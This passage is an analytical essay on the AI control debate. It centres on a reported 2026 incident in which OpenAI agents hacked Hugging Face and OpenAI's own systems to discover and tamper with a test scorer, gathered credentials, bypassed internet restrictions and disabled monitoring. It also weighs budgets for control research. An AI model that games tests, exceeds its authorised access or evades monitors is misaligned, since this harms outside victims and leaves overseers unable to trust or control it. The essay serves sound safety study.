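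Hugging Face recognised the attack first and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised this only on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

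Up to that point, events had gone much as Kulveit would have predicted. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem for weeks and kept testing, and then an attack on an outside victim made the problem impossible to ignore. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Better control would therefore probably have prevented both the attack and the public warning it provided. OpenAI might have published an account of the near miss, but it did not disclose the signs it saw in May and June until after the attack.

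An incident inside OpenAI supports Greenblatt's side of the argument. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Outsiders had little chance of noticing this. OpenAI discovered it because its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

METR's earlier work also suggests this. In May 2026, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It used extensive non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most people would never have heard of such incidents if nobody had looked for them.

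OpenAI was also more open than Kulveit's imagined company. It called the incident a "warning shot", published a technical report, and gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This is only modest evidence against his prediction, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of activity.

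### What were the agents trying to do?

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they quickly found a way to work out the answers, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected the cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it or tamper with it.

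The agents had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so this effort did nothing for their scores. Many of the agents were also stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The investigators found that the agents were rarely motivated to deceive people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term strategy. Hugging Face's staff had a similar impression. One employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

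So this may not have been scheming, though some details are less reassuring. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "swarm", while others gave up their own chance of success to help it. Some refused to take part because they thought the hacking was wrong.

The investigators' conclusion about motives is also not certain. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because reading everything themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous" about the rogue agents'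 reasoning.

The agents' motives matter to the dispute because Greenblatt's prediction was about AIs that want power. He had told Kulveit that he didn't expect accidents in public view, especially fatal ones, until it was too late. The attack was in public view, though nobody died, and it shows that an AI can cause a medium-sized incident without planning to take over. But a schemer would have had good reason not to leave 70,000 messages and files behind, so a company could learn a lot from AIs that cheat and leave evidence, yet still get no warning from one that is scheming.

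Cotra judged this incident to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was unsure whether people would get another warning as clear before it was too late, partly because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they found. The first reason supports building control now, and the second is close to Kulveit's complaint.

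### What did companies do?

OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal model that had done most of the hacking. It also stopped running its most advanced models on research work that let them execute code or reach the internet, then resumed that work in stages. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI took longer to restart its largest planned training run. It did so on 28 August, more than five weeks after tracing the attack to its own agents, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

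Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It had discovered the incidents itself and found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In February, the company had withdrawn a commitment to pause if its models became too capable for it to control (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused anyway, which is some evidence for Redwood's premise.

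A later episode at OpenAI is closer to the case Kulveit and Greenblatt were arguing about. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

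These companies were therefore willing to stop some work, at real cost, over behaviour they found in their own models. Kulveit was too pessimistic if he expected only a statement. But he had asked whether any company would shut down, and none did. The known pauses lasted weeks, and both companies went on to train stronger models. All the pauses also came after Hugging Face had made its attack public. The July accident may be why companies took later, smaller incidents so seriously, which would support Kulveit's view of how people learn.

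There are signs that such incidents could become routine. By late November 2026, Redwood Research had published *OpenAI agents keep disabling monitoring; is this being handled appropriately?* It answered "partly" and described remaining concerns about weak points in the monitoring and how little OpenAI had disclosed about which cases reach a human reviewer. If a company repeatedly catches its agents interfering with monitoring and keeps using them, each new catch probably makes a shutdown less likely.

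### What did governments do?

Governments mostly investigated and proposed laws. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. In Congress, supporters of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act hoped the incident would help their bills. The September accord between Donald Trump and six technology companies was voluntary.

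This response is weak if accidents are supposed to teach society. In the first week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people had already ignored nearly all of the potential warnings from the previous nine months. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but people soon moved on. The lesson there was somewhat different, because people had misused the AI and it hadn't acted on its own. Still, if society learns little from visible accidents, control does less harm by preventing them.

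A law requiring companies to report near misses could also remove much of the conflict between preventing accidents and learning from them. Kulveit's argument depends on companies keeping near misses quiet. Under such a law, a company could stop an attack by its model and the public could still find out about the attempt. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who supports both bills, complained that reporting was still voluntary and wanted to make it mandatory.

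Existing rules may not make such incidents public. *We have been warned* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report some internal safety incidents, but it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking. A failed attempt that hurt nobody would be even less likely to become public.

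### Could control speed up dangerous research?

Control might also shorten the time before uncontrollable AI arrives, a concern Habryka raised in his dialogue with Greenblatt. He expected companies to use control mainly to get capability research out of their AIs, because that work is easier to automate than safety research. Control could let a company use an untrustworthy model that it otherwise wouldn't dare to use, and so reach the next, more dangerous model sooner.

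He thought the field's incentives would make this worse. Control researchers want to show they can get useful work out of a model, and a more capable model does more useful work and may provide better evidence about scheming, so they will always have a reason to want the next one. And if controlled AIs could help people agree to slow down, the people with the earliest access to them would have strong reasons to use them against any such agreement.

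The effect depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose a company is 24 months away from an AI it can't control. Without AI help, it would do 24 months' worth of safety research in that time. Controlled AI doubles the speed of capability research, so the company now has only 12 months. If safety research goes 1.5 times as fast, the company gets less of it done than before. If it goes three times as fast, the company gets more done:

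12 months × 1.5 = 18 months' worth

12 months × 3 = 36 months' worth

Greenblatt replied that preventing sabotage and escape can be separated from making models more useful. If schemers in the example secretly ruined half of the 36 months' worth of safety research, the company would be back to 18 months' worth. Stopping the sabotage would restore the other 18 without bringing the uncontrollable AI any closer. Greenblatt added that AIs might want capability research to outpace safety research, so ignoring sabotage could be especially harmful. Habryka called this "a good point".

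Greenblatt conceded that research that only makes AIs more useful is less valuable because of this side effect. He didn't think the side effect was a reason for a company to go without control, but he accepted that it could make control research harmful on balance. Good safeguards make a company with a dangerous model safer, but research that makes safeguards easier to adopt may help every company run dangerous models sooner.

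The separation is harder to maintain in practice, because a safeguard that prevents an escape can also give a company the confidence to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These safeguards had slowed its research in August, but they also allowed it to resume. How much this counts against control depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. They made a dangerous activity safer if OpenAI would have restarted anyway, but if it would have waited much longer, they took away some of the time that safety researchers needed.

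### Is it wrong to use unwilling AIs?

Control also faces a moral objection, whether or not it leads to a catastrophe. If an AI has interests that matter morally, making it work under guard when it badly wants not to could be a serious wrong. Greenblatt agrees that this seems "decently evil", though he doesn't think it is particularly important to people mainly concerned with the long-term future.

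He would like companies to seek their AIs' consent by making deals with them. He also suggested a welfare department to ask the AIs about their preferences, which could begin with one part-time officer and grow as needed. A deal might fail because the AI prefers what it could get without one, or because it can't hold people to their promises. It may also be expensive to convince an AI, while it is working, that it has really made a deal.

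Consent would also be hard to interpret. Greenblatt wants companies to train their AIs not to argue against safety measures, and to hear welfare complaints separately. A model trained this way might agree to a deal because it had learned not to object, and a schemer might agree to gain trust. A refusal would be easier to believe, but the company would then have to decide whether to stop using a model it had spent a lot of money building.

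## How much safety research should go to control?

Someone can think control is worthwhile and still doubt that it should take people away from other safety research. Redwood Research asked for a large share in 2024, writing that control was worth investing in "to an extent at least similar to alignment". In his 2025 reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris mentioned a lower figure, saying he was unconvinced that control should get less than "say, 20%" of all safety research effort.

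The two requests are compatible. Safety research also includes work on misuse, cyber attacks and policy, so control could match alignment and still get only 20% of the total. Shlegeris meant that Wentworth's arguments hadn't persuaded him to go below 20%, and he wasn't proposing that figure as a target.

Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, asked for more. He guessed that his readers should split about evenly between the two fields, which gave an alignment researcher reading the post roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control. Taken literally, those figures imply that only about 9% of his readers were already working on control. (Xu himself spent most of his time on an alignment agenda.)

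In an essay, Redwood also considered how an AI company should assign a stronger and a weaker team when one has to make the next models less likely to scheme and the other has to keep those models under control. Redwood would give control to the stronger team if dangerous AI were coming within about eight years of 2024. A Redwood researcher who co-wrote the essay later explained that this advice was for a company expecting such AI within a year or so, not for research done further ahead. The advice applies more widely as those models get closer.

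Setting a share for control assumes that people can tell which research counts as control. A commenter on Xu's post objected that most research helps with both alignment and control. For example, developers might use a way of reading a model's internal signals to learn how to train better motives, or to detect that the model is about to do something dangerous. The Redwood author agreed that sorting research this way wasn't very productive, and said the useful distinction was between alignment and control as reasons for thinking a model safe. Xu wanted more people to look at existing alignment research and ask "how can this be helpful even if it fails to produce an aligned AI?", which they could do without changing fields.

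### Why the largest risk need not get the most effort

Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean most researchers should work on that danger. A town might lose 100 people a year to heart disease and ten to house fires, and still save more lives by spending its next £10,000 on smoke alarms than on heart disease.

Xu's rule is to move people between fields until one more researcher would reduce the chance of disaster equally in either. How much that researcher can achieve depends on whether anyone knows how to make progress, how many people have already taken the easy projects, and whether the work will be ready in time.

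In the comments, Wentworth accused Xu of an "epsilon fallacy", meaning adding up small improvements that don't matter. He argued that large projects have bottlenecks, and that work on anything else is almost useless. He would usually prefer a thousand people attacking the main bottleneck, each with a low chance of success, to a thousand making steady progress on something neglected.

Xu agreed that bottlenecks should come first but doubted that anyone could identify them just by thinking in advance. He said people have mostly found them by trying things, and that more work on control would help show where they were because so little had been done. Wentworth accepted that not knowing the bottlenecks would be a reasonable defence, but he thought people already knew enough in this case.

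Wentworth's rule is most convincing when a project needs every stage to succeed. If the last stage is almost certain to fail, making an earlier stage safer adds little to the project's chance of success.

### A model with two stages

Another commenter tried to use Wentworth's picture to work out a budget. The commenter assumed that early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that, if it doesn't, later AI has a 99% chance of causing one. Each billion dollars spent on a stage adds one unit to the log-odds of surviving that stage.

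The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Adding one unit therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72. At the early stage, this raises the chance of survival from 90% to 96.1%. At the later stage, it raises it from 1% to 2.67%. The overall chance of survival is:

with no extra spending: 90% × 1% = 0.9%

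with $1 billion on the early stage: 96.1% × 1% = 0.96%

with $1 billion on the later stage: 90% × 2.67% = 2.4%

(The commenter used rounder numbers, closer to a doubling of the odds, and got 0.95% and 1.8%.)

The first billion adds about 25 times as much to the chance of survival if it goes to the later stage. Even perfect control of early AI would raise the overall chance to only 1%. The commenter still concluded that people should spend billions on both, because both were very good value. That may be true if the money would otherwise go to something unrelated. But there are few researchers to divide between the two stages, and on these assumptions they should start with the later one.

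They shouldn't all stay there, though. For a small amount of spending, the percentage increase in the overall chance of survival is roughly proportional to the risk that remains at the stage receiving the money. The next dollar should therefore go to whichever stage is currently riskier. It takes about $6.8 billion to bring the later risk down to 10%, and after that the best plan is to split new money evenly:

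| Total budget | Later stage | Early stage | Share for the early stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $10 billion | $8.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 16% |
| $20 billion | $13.4 billion | $6.6 billion | 33% |

The same beliefs about risk can justify giving control either nothing or a third of the money, depending on the size of the budget. The dollar amounts aren't believable, because they depend on the assumption that safety research never gets harder to buy. Under that assumption, $10 billion would raise humanity's chance of survival from less than 1% to about 96%.

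### What would favour control?

The case for control would be stronger if the later stage were less dangerous, but that probably wouldn't be enough by itself. If progress costs the same at both stages, the first dollar should go to control only if the later risk starts below 10%. Shlegeris can't assume a low later risk, because he thinks most of the risk probably comes later.

Control could instead be cheaper to improve. To deserve the first dollar, it would need to be about ten times cheaper if the later risk is 99%, six times cheaper if it is 60%, and twice as cheap if it is 20%. Redwood claimed in 2024 that control was "much more tractable" than alignment, but it was comparing two ways of reducing the risk from scheming over the following eight years, not comparing control with preparing for superintelligence.

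The difference in effort could easily be large. Shlegeris has a list of about 40 things for companies to do, while Wentworth says nobody has any idea how to solve the later problems. But in this model, control can't remove more than the 10% early risk, however little effort it takes. That would justify doing control research first, but not doing a very large amount of it in total.

The model changes much more if later safety depends on early safety. Suppose honest research by early AI would cut the later risk from 99% to 50%, but there is a 25% chance that the AI is scheming and ruins the research. The separate 10% risk of an early catastrophe stays the same. The overall chance of survival is:

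if nobody prevents the sabotage: 90% × (75% × 50% + 25% × 1%) = 34%

if control prevents it: 90% × 50% = 45%

Control now adds 11 percentage points. In the commenter's version, where the two stages don't affect each other, perfect control added 0.1.

The 11 points depend on the honest research being good. If it is slop and the later risk stays at 99%, preventing sabotage adds nothing. How much research someone thinks control deserves should therefore depend heavily on whether they expect early AI to be dishonest, incompetent or both.

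Research on early AI can also teach people things that help with later AI. Wei Dai, another commenter on Xu's post, doubted that control research would do much of this. He had similar objections to easy alignment methods that wouldn't work on stronger models, but thought they might at least offer some insight into the harder problems. This counts in alignment's favour, even for someone who thinks control is more urgent.

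Habryka thought people were neglecting the difficult and important job of working out how to use powerful AIs to bring about a global halt or make unprecedented progress on alignment. He rarely saw people who had started thinking about control take this on, and they mostly came up with new commercial uses for AI. When someone asked whether Redwood had written down what useful work its controlled AIs would do, the reply was that it needed to, and that its current answer was "ok but not amazing". If control is valuable mainly because of the research it protects, the next person to join the field might do more good by planning that research than by designing another safeguard.

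### How Redwood spreads its own effort

Control techniques are the largest single category of solutions in the reading list that Redwood last updated in July 2025. It has 15 entries under "The main plan: develop control techniques" and eight under "Spreading our bets". The eight include making deals with early schemers, stopping bad values from spreading between AIs, handing over safety work, and a post by Greenblatt called *Jankily Controlling Superintelligence*. Other headings cover what to do after catching a scheming AI and how a developer could argue that its model is safe. (Counting entries is a crude measure of effort, since some are research papers and others are short notes.)

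The mix looked broader in 2026. Of the eight posts Redwood released as audio between 11 May and 10 June, only *Retrying vs Resampling in AI Control* directly compared control techniques. Others covered how much models can reason without writing anything down, how quickly AI might progress once it does all AI research, and how to build misaligned test models that don't quickly lose their bad behaviour when trained on something harmless.

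Two of the posts were about detecting misalignment. One proposed training a weaker model to imitate one suspected of misalignment, in the hope that the copy would pick up any bad motives but be worse at hiding them. In the other, Alex Mallen argued that an AI could start out with mostly good motives and develop dangerous ones while in use. He considers this the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future. If he is right, a model could honestly pass an alignment test before release and still need control later.

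By late November, Redwood's home page also featured an argument for making AI better at conceptual reasoning, roughly the kind used in philosophy, because alignment especially needs it. This is close to Wentworth's concern about slop. So Redwood wants more people to work on control, but its own researchers spend some time on problems that control can't solve.

Shlegeris has also become less confident that lowering the burden of safeguards is the best way to reduce risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which he wrote in June 2026, distinguishes two ways to make a company safer. Researchers can invent safeguards that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or people can get the company to sacrifice more for safety.

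Less burdensome safeguards clearly help a company that shares Shlegeris's concerns but has a competitor close behind, because it can slow down only so much and will get as much safety as it can within that limit. They can also help when a company cares less than he does. For instance, worried employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes some concessions, and then choose the ones that reduce risk most.

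But a company may be trying to satisfy people with other priorities, such as regulators, the public, or employees who haven't thought much about the problem. Suppose it will accept a 5% slowdown, which is enough to implement control measures that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A regulator asks instead for a certificate that would slow the company just as much but cut the risk only to 19%, and the company gets the certificate. Reducing the slowdown from control measures might change nothing, because nobody whose opinion matters to the company is asking for them.

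In these cases, Shlegeris thinks people should choose their demands partly by how easy they are to explain, check and win support for. Control has an advantage because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment, even if the company isn't very sincere about making it work. He doesn't expect the law to solve the problem by setting a maximum risk. He thinks companies may impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and that a government that agreed with him would take much more drastic action than debating which of those levels to allow.

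He still thinks a few employees could prevent a good deal of harm by quietly adding safeguards that require little of their company. But he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices, and he worries that seeing things from the companies' side had led him to focus too much on what people can do with little influence. One reader doubted the smaller safeguards for another reason, which was that models' improving hacking skills might wipe out many of the gains.

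If Shlegeris is right, some of the next work on control should be getting companies to use it properly, which won't show up in counts of research posts or researchers.

### Who has adopted control?

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a control plan that treats AI agents working inside Google as potential "insider threats", as Redwood had recommended (Shah and Flynn, *Securing the future of AI agents*, 2026). The threats include agents stealing model weights and quietly damaging safety research, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026). Shah and Flynn thank Shlegeris and Greenblatt in the acknowledgements, so Redwood had at least some contact with the people who wrote the plan.

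Google had already built part of it, a prototype monitoring system that had analysed a million coding tasks, with people reviewing what it flagged. Most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to complete it, rather than from hostile intent. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the system would cope with a schemer. But these mistakes give Google an ordinary business reason to pay for monitoring, and the company has already used the results to build a live monitor that can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

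*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) is still an early plan, labelled version 0.1. It recommends stronger measures for more capable models because, according to a post with the same title, controlling them is increasingly costly.

In 2024, Redwood wanted companies to consider committing to control every model that might plausibly scheme, including those used only internally, until they had "an extremely solid argument for alignment". Google's plan makes a similar assumption about its agents but keeps alignment as the "primary defense", as OpenAI does. Shah and Flynn don't say what share of Google's safety staff or budget goes to control, so their account doesn't show whether it comes close to equal investment.

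OpenAI and Anthropic also use some control measures. Both already have a separate model monitor their agents and flag dangerous actions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*. Redwood advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One OpenAI employee and one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

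The British government has adopted control as a research subject. In *Our Research Agenda*, the government's AISI says it investigates whether advanced AI systems are controlled and aligned well enough for their capabilities. AISI says it studies control because nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable AI will act as people intend, and because safeguards against human misuse aren't designed to resist a misaligned AI.

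AISI's work on control has grown quickly. In 2025, AISI published a paper on evaluating control measures, released a software library for control experiments, and tested systems for monitoring coding agents. It also started work on "white box" control, which uses a model's internal signals. (A Redwood researcher told readers of Xu's post that Redwood had concentrated too much on black-box methods. It had preferred them because they made it easier to argue cautiously and clearly that a model was safe, but companies probably weren't going to make such arguments anyway.)

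By July 2026, AISI had a Control Red Team testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. Its job advertisement *Sub Team Lead* says that the institute's partnerships let it directly influence control measures. AISI pursues alignment as well as control. Another advertisement, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, describes a separate team that looks for misalignment and works closely with the others. AISI's Alignment Project also includes control among its research areas, which makes it even harder to say what share each field gets.

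All this weakens one of the original arguments for moving people into control. In early 2024, Redwood knew of no research besides its own paper that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation. Now a government institute has a control team and at least three leading companies use some form of monitoring, so one more researcher probably adds less than one did then.

Much work remains, especially on evaluations. In November 2026, AISI published a case study in which one component of an evaluation could undermine the claim that a monitor was reliable. In the discussion of Xu's post, one defender of control had already suggested working more on evaluation than on new techniques, so that it would be relatively clear when control had stopped working and harder for a company to use control as an excuse to continue.
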